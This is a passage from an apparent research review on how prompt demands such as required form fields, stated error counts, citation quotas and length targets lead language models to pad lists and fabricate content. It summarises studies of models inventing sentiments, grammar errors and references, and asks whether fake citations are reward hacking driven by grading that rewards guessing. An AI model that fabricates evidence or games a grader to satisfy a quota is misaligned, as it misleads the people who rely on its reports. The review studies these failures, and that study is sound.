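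Usman concludes that forms cause hallucination in general, but the table supports this less well than he suggests. Nine of the thirteen models described the imaginary reaction in at least 82% of their free-text answers, so the form could hardly make them worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented reactions in about half of its free-text answers but none with the required form, which it refused to fill in. Only GPT-5.5 went from almost never inventing a reaction in free text to always inventing one in the form.

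A second test shows which parts of a form lead a model to invent answers. Usman wrote 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, and asked GPT-5.5 for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote. The sentiment field had a fixed set of answers, and GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment for all 20 tickets. It invented complaints for only 3, although the form set a minimum number of them. It never invented a quote, and instead wrote things like "no quote available".

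Usman concludes that models invent content in fields that leave no room for a hedge. This explains the sentiment field and the quotes. But he also counts lists with a minimum length among such fields, and GPT-5.5 avoided inventing complaints in 17 of 20 cases. For the social media posts, however, the same model did list themes from replies that did not exist.

All three Claude models declined to make anything up about the silent customers. Opus instead returned a short form of its own with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which Usman calls a structured refusal. A program can read such an answer but would probably crash on a refusal in prose. When the tickets included a transcript, the Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing everything.

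### Stating the number as a fact

A user who writes "this text contains exactly six errors" is asking the model for six errors and also telling it that six exist. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested the effect of such statements on six models, using 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. The prompts gave the true number of errors, two too many, two too few or, as a baseline, no number.

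When the number of errors given in the prompt rose by 4, from two below the true count to two above it, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. When the number was too high, they reported exactly that many errors in 93–100% of their answers. The two Gemini models hardly changed the number they reported, and reported too few errors whatever the prompt.

Yang gave GPT-4o one passage with four errors. When he didn't say how many there were, it found one, the word "theirselves". When he told it there were six, it reported "theirselves" and five more. Four of those were nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks, and the fifth was an article that the sentence did not need. The model still missed the other three real errors.

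The number of errors Yang told the models to expect also affected how well their reported errors matched the real ones. He scored the match from 0 to 1, giving more weight to avoiding false reports than to finding every error. All four GPT and Claude models scored 0.09 to 0.11 higher when he understated the number of errors by two than when he overstated it by two.

But giving a model a number can also limit how many errors it reports. GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average when given no number, and exactly two too many when given a number that was two too high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reported fewer excess errors with the inflated number than with none. Some of the excess errors may be real, because the reference count came from one annotator, who could have overlooked errors or been more lenient about style. Even so, asking for more than the evidence holds does not always increase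 padding, because the effect depends on how much the model would have written anyway.

Yang can't tell whether the models believed the number, copied it or took it as an order. This matters for reports because users often combine a claim about the evidence with an instruction. "Summarize the five main causes" asks for five causes and also implies that there are five, while a minimum in a schema implies nothing about what the document contains.

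An older experiment, *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), had models complete lists from memory, without any document. One prompt was "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", though the rings have only five. None of the 95 questions in the main set had more than 15 correct answers. The models usually began with correct answers, then invented some, and ended by repeating themselves. Larger models repeated less and invented more, which makes their errors harder to spot.

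Models still invented answers when the prompt didn't specify a number. In the Pythia family, the average number of invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2 between smaller and larger models. When Ivgi and colleagues asked models trained to follow instructions to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them invented even more. Permission to stop worked much better in Barali and Paudel's experiment, perhaps because a model can detect the end of the items in a document more easily than the limits of its memory. Their models were also two years newer, which may also have helped.

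### Whether padding is only obedience

Barali and Paudel count it as a failure when a model pads a list to reach the schema's minimum of three entries, though they partly agree that the fault lies with the developer who set the minimum. They reason that the instruction to list all the requests concerns the particular email, while a developer writes a schema once for thousands of documents. They add that if the minimum took priority, any filler would count as a correct answer, even if the model invented it.

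The objection is about who deserves the blame. If models pad their reports because they obey the demand, the demand still causes the padding, and a developer who removes it will get less padding. It makes little difference to the reader whether a false statement came from obedience or confusion.

Whether models pad lists out of obedience matters for choosing a remedy. If a model pads only because it was told to reach a certain number, it should stop when the prompt allows fewer entries. Seven of Barali and Paudel's eight models did write shorter lists when given that permission. Obedience explains other results less well. Models could have met the enforced minimum by writing "N/A" in the forced slots, but half of those lists were still padded. A third of the lists were too long even when the prompt didn't ask for a number. In every field, Usman's nine open-weight models also had a valid alternative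 to making something up, but they invented a reaction in at least 60% of their answers. The best explanation is probably that models already lean towards giving an answer, and that a demand for a certain number makes this worse.

A report prompt usually contains two instructions that can conflict, one to cover everything and another to stick to the evidence. Usman tested a similar conflict by telling six models not to infer sentiment, then giving them the form that required one. Four of them, including GPT-5.5, filled it in as often as before. He ran only ten trials per model, and the form was stricter than any report. But the result is a reason not to rely on a general warning against speculation to offset an instruction to cover everything.

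### From lists to reports

None of these four experiments involved a research report. In a report, k would be the number of sources the prompt requires and n the number that bear on the question. In the hospital example, an instruction to use all three sources creates at least one forced slot, for the history of the building. But Barali and Paudel never set k above 5, while ORKG's program can pass 36 notes to its writer. Nobody knows whether models would fill 20 forced slots at the same rate as two.

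The instruction is also less harmful in a report than experiments with lists might suggest. In a list of requests, "Thanks, Alan" is an error because its place in the list implies that it is a request. A sentence in a report, such as "The hospital opened in 1962", carries no such implication and is still faithful to its source. Most of the padding in Barali and Paudel's experiment was real text, so the same behavior in a report would mostly make it longer and less relevant, not less faithful.

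This changes when the prompt asks for a particular kind of finding. Suppose it requires three causes of the rise in medication errors, and the sources name none. A model might write "40% of the nurses sleep under six hours" under the heading "Causes". The survey supports that sentence, but the heading adds a causal claim that no source makes. A judge model that checks the sentence against the survey will pass it. Requests for a set number of causes, trends or themes are therefore riskier than a request to mention every source, and closer to what these experiments tested.

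In prose, a writer can also use an irrelevant source faithfully by saying that it has nothing on the topic. "A history of the building contains nothing about staffing" covers the third source in one sentence. GPT-5.5 did much the same in the quote field of the support tickets. Few parts of a report force a choice from a fixed set of answers, as the sentiment field did, although a comparison table with a rating in every cell would come close. Models may not say that a source has nothing relevant, though, since many of them ignored "N/A" and "insufficient evidence" when those answers were available.

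An instruction to use every source may also change little if models already use almost everything they receive. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 real papers on one machine learning topic and asked for a short review or an opinion piece. In pilot runs without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the papers, so an instruction to use all of them would have added only three to eight. With a limit of ten, the models cited 9.6 to 10 papers on average, and at most 1.2% of references were invented. So when suitable sources are plentiful, models can fill a quota while inventing very few references. However, Alemohammad and colleagues did not check whether the reviews described the papers correctly, and a real search would return a more mixed set of sources.

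Human writers also cite sources they could do without. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for model-written surveys of earlier research, used a program to sort the citations in comparable sections written by people. Many of these sections contained a large number of citations that the program classified as non-essential. The paper notes that such citations can help the narrative or give context, so a dispensable source in a model's report is not always a fault.

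Models do pad in prose, however. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), researchers had models fill in the review form of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and searched the answers for stock criticisms that would fit almost any paper, such as a call for more analysis of the model's settings. Llama used each phrase in 9 to 37 of 50 reviews, and GPT in 0 to 8. In the ethics field, Qwen explained at length why a paper needed no ethics review, although the form offered "No ethics review needed" as a complete answer. This looks like padding, but we can't tell how much of it the form caused without reviews written outside the form to compare.

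One experiment, *PseudoBench* (2026), did change the prompt for complete reports. It gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 200 pseudoscientific ideas to write up. The original prompt encouraged Codex to support the idea, and it declined to do so in 7.0% of the reports. With a neutral prompt, this rose to 48.5%, while the reports' quality score fell by only 0.9 points. The original prompt encouraged support for a claim rather than coverage of sources, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to instructions to use every source. But the experiment shows that the wording of a prompt can greatly change the argument of a complete report, and that a general quality score may not reflect the change.

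The results for closed models, which run most commercial research products, are mixed. Barali and Paudel tested none, but warn that closed models may pad less. GPT-5.5 invented only 3 lists of complaints in 20 trials, which fits that expectation, as do the Claude models' refusals. But GPT-5.5 also invented 40 sentiments in 40 trials, and the GPT and Claude models Yang tested nearly always matched an inflated error count. None of these studies covers the models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anyone with ordinary access to the newest closed models could repeat the tests that Barali and Paudel ran without an enforced minimum.

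## Requests for citations and the training behind them

A request for references can also create forced slots, for example when a user asks for five and the model can recall only two. The model's response then depends largely on whether it has documents to cite.

### References from memory

A model with documents in its prompt may cite the wrong one for a claim, but it can copy a real title or number instead of inventing a reference. This is probably why Alemohammad and colleagues, who supplied the papers, found so few invented references.

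Without documents, the model has to reconstruct each reference from its training. It can easily learn the format, because nearly all references have authors, a year, a title and a journal or publisher. Learning who wrote which paper is harder, because there is no pattern to learn and the training text may mention an obscure paper only once. Birthdays also follow no pattern, and in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified setting that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, a model should recall famous papers but invent details of obscure ones, while formatting both correctly.

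Deep research systems search before they write, which should remove much of the problem. But if a developer asked for a citation after every claim, a writer like the one in ORKG's program would have to guess, because it isn't given the page each note came from.

### What happens when a prompt asks for two citations

Naboulsi (2026) ran the largest experiment on this question, described in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* He assembled 900 questions on US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation.

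He put them to twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, of three open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, he tested the base version, trained only to predict text, and versions from three stages of post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer. None of the models could search.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. The first was the question alone. The second asked for "at least two academic citations". The third said admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources. Naboulsi then looked up the citations in databases of papers and court cases, and a judge model searched the web for any the databases did not confirm.

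The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation. An answer without citations counts as having none.

| | Question alone | Request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

Only the prompt changed within each row, so the request for citations must have caused the change. The request's effect on fabrication was 39.5 − (−8.3) = 47.8 percentage points higher in post-trained models than in base models, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

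The 47.8 points make post-training look somewhat worse than it is, because the base models mostly ignored the request for citations and so fabricated few. Across all four prompts, the base version of OLMo 2 cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version.

Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a base version of Qwen2.5-72B that does cite a lot. The share of its answers with a fabricated citation rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as in the post-trained models. With the added checkpoints, the interaction fell to 41.5 points, but the rise among post-trained models was still about 40 points (from 35.2% to 74.9%), hardly different from before, so that rise is the more dependable result.

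### Longer answers and more citations

A model asked for citations might fabricate more only because it writes more. The prompt that asked for three paragraphs controlled for this. Among the twelve checkpoints, it raised the share of post-trained answers with a fabricated citation from 34.3% to 45.5%, while the request for citations raised it to 73.8%. Asking for length therefore increased fabrication by itself, but asking for citations increased it by about 28 points more.

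The size of this gap depends on how Naboulsi checked the citations. Under his preregistered plan, he accepted any citation that the databases matched to a real work, but 8 of the 20 matches he checked by hand were fabricated. He then had the judge model recheck 6,852 matches, and it rejected about a quarter of them. Without this correction, the gap between the two prompts is only 12.6 points. That figure is probably too low, because the unreliable matches were most common in answers to the request for citations. But in a hand-checked sample, 12 of the 60 citations the judge labeled fabricated were real, and Naboulsi did all the hand-checking himself. The request for citations had the larger effect in both calculations, but the size of that effect is uncertain by a factor of two.

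Much of the effect comes from the number of citations. Suppose every citation a model writes from memory has a 40% chance of being fake. Going from one citation to two then raises the chance that an answer contains a fake from 40% to 64%, although each citation is as reliable as before. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the interaction between the request and post-training shrank from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no interaction. He warns that the adjustment doesn't neatly divide the effect, because the request itself raises the number of citations.

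Naboulsi's pilot study of a single Claude Haiku model found the opposite. Asking for a longer answer increased fabrication more than asking for citations did, by 2 to 7 percentage points depending on the calculation. The main experiment included no closed models, so it can't show which pattern is typical of them.

The prompt that welcomed uncertainty reduced citing, as intended, with 31.9% of all answers containing a citation, compared with 67.7% for the question alone. But Naboulsi never combined this permission with the request for two citations, whereas Barali and Paudel set a minimum and also allowed fewer. We therefore don't know how well such permission would offset a direct request.

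### Whether fake citations are reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to represent. If raters prefer answers with references but rarely look them up, training on their ratings could teach a model to invent references. Naboulsi set out to test this explanation against the simpler one that models fabricate references because they can't recall real ones.

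Some of his results fit the reward-hacking explanation. On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the finished models. He also built a small preference model that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors and journals looked plausible. It scored the finished OLMo 2 model's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, close to chance, so the higher scores came from the number of citations and the plausible names added almost nothing. This shows that a grader that checks only surface features would favor the models that fabricate more, but nobody had used this grader to train them.

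Contrary to his main prediction, post-training increased fabrication about as steeply on questions about famous works as on questions about obscure ones. He had expected a larger increase for the obscure works, because a real reference exists but the model probably can't recall it. With twelve checkpoints, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he predicted. The chance rose to 83% with fifteen checkpoints, but the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

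The timing of the increase also fits the reward explanation poorly. Compared with base models, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times higher after the first stage of post-training, and about 17 times higher after the second and third. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate example answers, and nobody scores the answers it writes itself. Most of the change therefore came before any direct reward, although developers may choose examples that look well sourced, so raters' preferences could still have an indirect influence.

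Naboulsi's answer to whether reward hacking leads models to fabricate sources is "possibly, but not proven". Another possible explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that obeys a request for sources without being able to look any up will invent some. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes too.

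### Asking for a wider survey

Asking for breadth had mixed effects in an experiment by Zhao, Tang and Qian (*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, 2026). They gave four models 144 questions (which they call claims) from six fields, again without search. The baseline prompt asked for one paragraph with five citations. A survey prompt asked for a review of related work, organized into three or four approaches, with eight citations. A third prompt asked for five citations within a range of recent years, a fourth told the model not to claim access to its training documents, and a fifth combined all these demands.

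A program looked for each of the 17,443 resulting citations in two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar. It scored how similar the closest record was to the citation, with 60% of the weight on the title, 20% on the authors, 15% on the year and 5% on the journal or conference. Citations that scored at least 0.85 counted as real, and those below 0.60 counted as fabricated.

| Model | Real references, baseline | Real references, survey | Change (95% interval) |
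|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.381 | 0.475 | +0.094 (0.028 to 0.162) |
| GPT-4o | 0.235 | 0.203 | −0.032 (−0.092 to 0.029) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.068 | 0.038 | −0.030 (−0.048 to −0.013) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.090 | 0.020 | −0.070 (−0.101 to −0.041) |

Claude Sonnet's result is evidence against the idea that asking for breadth always makes references worse. Multiplying the shares by the average number of citations gives about 1.9 real references per baseline answer and 3.8 per survey. However, the number of references that the program could not confirm also rose, from about 3.1 to 4.2. Qwen's surveys had fewer real references and more fabricated ones than its baseline answers.

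Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet could recall enough real references. If so, whether a request for citations does harm depends on how many suitable references the model can recall, just as the harm from a minimum list length depends on how many items the document contains. A survey may also be easier for a model that knows the literature, because the model can cite a field's standard works instead of evidence for one particular point.

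The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the survey prompt changed both the kind of writing and the number of citations. Zhao and colleagues raised the number from five to eight because five would leave fewer than two for each approach. They correctly argue that this does not affect how they measure the results, which are shares, but it may affect the results themselves. If a model gives its best-remembered references first, the sixth, seventh and eighth will be worse than the first five. Asking for eight may therefore have reduced Claude Sonnet's gain and caused part of Qwen's fall. A survey prompt with five citations, or a baseline prompt with eight, would have settled this.

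The prompt with the date range allows a cleaner comparison with the baseline, because both asked for five citations. Claude Sonnet's share of real references fell from 0.381 to 0.119, and GPT-4o's from 0.235 to 0.019. Most of the references could not be confirmed, but the models still met the conditions that a reader could check at a glance. They gave almost exactly five references each time, and at most 2.6% fell outside the requested years. When Zhao and colleagues combined all the demands, the share of real references fell below 1% for every model except Claude Sonnet, but the answers still averaged more than seven citations.

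The shares of real references are probably a little too low. Between 36% and 61% of citations in each set scored between 0.60 and 0.85, which left it unclear whether they matched a real record. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. Reassigning the uncertain citations in these proportions raised the shares of both real and fabricated references but did not change the direction of any effect.

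Both experiments are a poor guide to the newest systems. Zhao and colleagues tested models that were already old in 2026, and Naboulsi tested only open-weight models up to 72 billion parameters. Searching reduces hallucination, but Naboulsi cites an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools with access to case law still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Neither experiment tested whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for, which is a larger gap for research reports. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for the wrong claim, but he told his judge to check only whether each work existed.

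### Why a model guesses

A model asked for two citations could give one and say that it knows no other. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models discourages such answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, for example, guessing earns an average of 0.3 points and "I don't know" earns none.

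If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and the model scores higher by saying that it doesn't know. In general, if p is the chance that the answer is right and L is the penalty for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

Ordinary accuracy scoring can rank a cautious model below one that gives far more wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 75% of questions wrongly and declined to answer 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. But o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy because it answered slightly more questions correctly (24% against 22%).

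Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One of the nine was IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. If a test of this kind asked for two citations, an answer with two invented ones would pass and an answer with only one real one would fail.

This is mainly an argument about incentives, and it doesn't prove that test scores caused any particular model to fabricate. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues add an experiment on how scores could influence developers. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. A developer who judged by accuracy alone would therefore reject this safeguard. The researchers propose stating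 the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and otherwise decline to answer.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess. As the 2025 paper points out, ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find a confident answer. A research system that must meet a citation quota with poor search results has much the same incentive.

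Kalai and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which post-training reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model may also contain some of the information it would need to decline a request rather than fabricate a citation. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of one 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier would rate the fabricated one as more likely to be fake about 89% of the time. He cautions that this doesn't mean the model knows which citations are fake, but the result suggests that developers could train models to use this signal.

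### Following instructions and staying with the source

The experiments on invented references gave the models no documents. *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an older study, supplied them, which makes it closer to report writing. The researchers first trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, on tasks with supplied passages, such as summarizing a news article. They then trained it on general instructions and conversations, the kind of data developers use to make chat models.

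The second round of training raised the model's score for following instructions from 0.30 to 0.74, as intended. But its faithfulness score on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The prompts for these tasks included an instruction not to add information from outside the passages, so the model became worse at following that instruction even as it improved at following instructions in general.

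Longer answers explain only part of the fall in faithfulness. The extra training made the model write more, and faithfulness fell most in long answers, but Wu and colleagues also found a substantial fall among answers no longer than the reference answer. The scoring method may explain some of the rest, because it compared each sentence of the answer with one source sentence at a time.

The researchers also ran the training in the opposite order. They started with Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA-7B, and tried several ways to make it more faithful.

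| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with passages only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Tasks with passages and general instructions, mixed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The same mix, then 2,000 of its own best-rated answers | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Training on only one kind of task damaged the other skill, while training on a mix of the two preserved most of both. For the last row, the researchers had the mixed model write many answers to each prompt, scored them for faithfulness, instruction following and task performance, and trained the model on the highest-scoring answers. This made it much more faithful while barely reducing its instruction following. The researchers used similar automatic measures to select the training answers and grade the final model, which may inflate the gain, although the gain also appeared on datasets kept out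 of training.

So whether obeying a prompt conflicts with staying faithful to the source depends on what developers train a model to do. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 don't show how strong the conflict is in current models.

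## Report length and the accuracy of added claims

An instruction to use every source usually makes a report longer, even when the prompt sets no length. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words from one research assistant and found that the longer ones generally cited more references. If length alone makes claims less accurate, the instruction could reduce a report's accuracy even when every source is relevant.

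*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, but a hard question could cause both the errors and the length. Comparing long answers with short ones therefore can't settle whether length itself causes errors.

### Longer answers from memory

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by changing only the length requested from GPT-4o. The researchers, a different group from the Zhao, Tang and Qian who tested citation prompts, asked for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They gave GPT-4o no documents to work from.

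A program split each answer into claims and checked each claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support the claim, the program ran a Google search. Claims that neither source supported counted as false. The program agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of 786 claims.

In the biographies, the share of accurate claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

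These falls look small, but a longer answer also contains more claims. Suppose a biography makes ten claims per 100 words:

| Length of biography | Claims | Accurate | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 10 | 9.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 words | 50 | 45.25 | 4.75 |
| Difference | 40 | 35.80 | 4.20 |

The longer biography has five times as many claims as the shorter one but more than eight times as many false ones, about 4.8 compared with 0.6. If the longer biography keeps everything in the shorter one, 35.8 of its 40 added claims are accurate, or 89.5%. In the descriptions, 96.6% of the added claims are accurate, and false claims rise from about 0.2 to 1.6. These percentages would be the same for any fixed number of claims per 100 words.

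The same arithmetic, using the figure for 200 words, gives an accuracy of 89.9% for the claims added between 100 and 200 words and 89.4% for those added between 200 and 500 words. The added claims are less accurate than the first ten, but they hardly get worse as the answer grows. The average keeps falling because the first ten claims make up a shrinking share of the answer. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues found that 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence of a biography were accurate, compared with 92.0% in the second. GPT-4o seems to start with the claims it is most likely to get right.

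Part of the fall in accuracy may come from how the claims were checked. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, which are harder to confirm on Wikipedia or in a few search results even when they are true.

### Why the later claims are less accurate

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies: that early errors lead to later ones, that accuracy is harder to maintain in a long text, and that the model runs out of facts it knows well.

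To see whether errors spread, they first checked whether false claims came in clusters. A claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was almost no relation between claims further apart. They then put a mistake into the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only 0.5 percentage points, and the accuracy of everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence about small slips, but little else in a biography depends on a birth date. A false claim about the person's profession might lead to more errors.

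To test whether the length of earlier text affects accuracy, they asked for a section on the person's early life followed by one on the person's career. They varied the first section from 100 to 500 words, kept the second at 200, and scored only the second. Its accuracy was 92.5% after a short first section and 92.3% after a long one. The result was similar when the first section covered personal life instead.

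Finally, they compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words divided equally between two. Both sets of answers covered the same topics at the same total length. Dividing the words between topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and personal life, for example, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the decline occurs mainly because the model runs out of well-known facts. They could not observe what GPT-4o knew, but this explanation fits the results best.

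Other experiments suggest that earlier errors play a larger part in later ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for the same facts one at a time and several at once. Most models were less accurate when asked for several, and accuracy fell by about 5% with each position in the list of requests. Errors also tended to follow errors, and correct answers to follow correct ones. The prompts specified which facts to give, so the decline can't be explained by models choosing more obscure facts as they went on. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) argues that hallucinations snowball within a response, and do so faster in bigger models. Changing how its models chose their words lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 13 to 33 percentage points, with almost no change in length. These figures are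 upper limits because the researchers picked the best setting for each model afterwards, but they show that the error rate can change a great deal with little change in length.

### Longer answers from supplied sources

The biographies measure factual accuracy from memory, whereas a report writer can keep adding accurate claims as long as its notes or pages contain something relevant. The biography results are therefore most relevant when a report's minimum length exceeds what its sources can fill. An instruction to use every source is different because the sources provide material for the extra claims, even if some of that material is irrelevant.

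In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) varied answer length by giving GPT-5.1 each of 50 questions under three prompts, with the same retrieved passages each time. GPT-5.1 also judged what share of each answer's claims the passages supported.

| Instruction | Average length (tokens) | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one short sentence | 40 | 82.3% |
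| Answer based on the context | 62 | 86.2% |
| Answer in detail with supporting facts | 249 | 64.4% |

Asking for detail clearly made the answers less faithful, and asking for a single sentence did not make them more faithful than the neutral prompt did. The detailed answers did worst on SQuAD, a set of questions that can be answered with a short phrase from a passage. Only 53.9% of their claims on that set had support. A likely reason is that the passages held little else worth saying about those questions.

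The detailed answers contained a larger share of unsupported claims, but Levy and colleagues conclude that short answers do well only because they contain fewer claims to check. After they adjusted statistically for length, the detailed answers scored highest. The score is already a share of claims, though, so having fewer claims doesn't automatically raise it. The adjustment also removes much of what the instruction did, which was to make the answers longer.

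Another of their comparisons had the opposite result. The share of supported claims was 61.3% with a prompt for one concise sentence and 77.4% with a prompt that allowed longer answers but told the model to cite a passage for each claim and to say when the context was insufficient. The prompts differ in several ways, so the gain can't be attributed to length. It suggests that an instruction about evidence can outweigh the effect of a longer answer.

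*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found a similar decline within summaries of long documents, where hallucinations increase towards the end, especially in longer summaries. A long document usually has enough material for a summary, so running out of facts probably doesn't fully explain the decline when a model works from a source.

Models also add unsupported material when the source is short, even without a length target. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models edited doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. Replies of over 600 characters kept about the same number of facts, but those under 200 characters contained 45% to 90% more after editing. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of grounded facts was 12 to 23 percentage points lower in the short replies than in the long ones. Gemini also added facts to short replies,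 but 90–95% of its facts were grounded regardless of length.

### How much of each source the model reads

If a model has room for only a fixed amount of text, using more sources means reading less of each. With room for 24,000 characters, for example, it could read 1,500 characters from each of 16 sources or 400 from each of 60.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how much this matters for a small research agent on a laptop. The agent used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from the title and abstract of a real paper. Chaganti counted the works cited in each paper, 17.7 on average, as the relevant sources. The model received either its own search results or the relevant sources, with each source cut to its first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters.

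| Characters per source | Faithfulness, search results | Relevant papers cited, search results | Faithfulness, relevant papers supplied | Relevant papers cited, relevant papers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 40.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| 800 | 55.4% | 39.2% | 51.3% | 62.7% |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 52.4% | 60.5% |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 39.6% | 58.0% | 60.4% |

Faithfulness here covers only claims with citations. It rose substantially as the model read more of each source, and scores from a second judge model showed the same pattern. The share of relevant papers cited hardly changed. Chaganti calls this share citation recall, but it is a form of source coverage.

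When the model saw only 400 characters per source, it was less faithful with the relevant papers than with ordinary search results. Chaganti suggests that the relevant papers led it to make harder claims, which it couldn't support from so little text. Systems that pass on short notes or extracts and then require the writer to cite them all may have the same problem.

The agent also had little to gain from an instruction to use every source. Its search found only 43.2% of the relevant papers, and it already cited more than 90% of those. Citing all of them would have raised coverage from about 40% to 43%, and raising it further would require a better search.

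Chaganti gave every draft in this experiment the same limit of 2,000 tokens. When the model used search results and read more of each, its briefs grew from 1,439 to 1,674 tokens on average and became more faithful, so longer briefs are not always less faithful. Chaganti also generated a set of short briefs but warns against comparing them with the long ones. Within that set, a step that removed unsupported claims raised faithfulness from 43.7% to 68.9%, while the share of relevant papers cited fell from 38.5% to 26.7%.

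Even in the best case, the sources failed to support about 42% of the model's cited claims, and more than half of its sentences had no citation and so no score. The study covers one small model. The gain may come partly from reaching the body of the paper, since the first 400 characters are mostly title and abstract.

### When brevity causes errors

Asking for short answers can also increase errors. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) turned satirical articles and misleading forum posts into serious questions for 17 models. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the two governments.

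The researchers asked each question with neutral instructions and with instructions to answer briefly or "in a few words". The instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, by up to 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o and all three Claude models tested, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, explains that rebutting a false premise takes more room than accepting it. This is plausible, but lack of room can't be the whole reason, because "No such plan exists" is as short as any invented answer. A request for a few words may also signal that the user wants a name or a number. Either way, the finding applies mainly to very short answers. An 800-word limit leaves a report plenty of room to correct a false premise.

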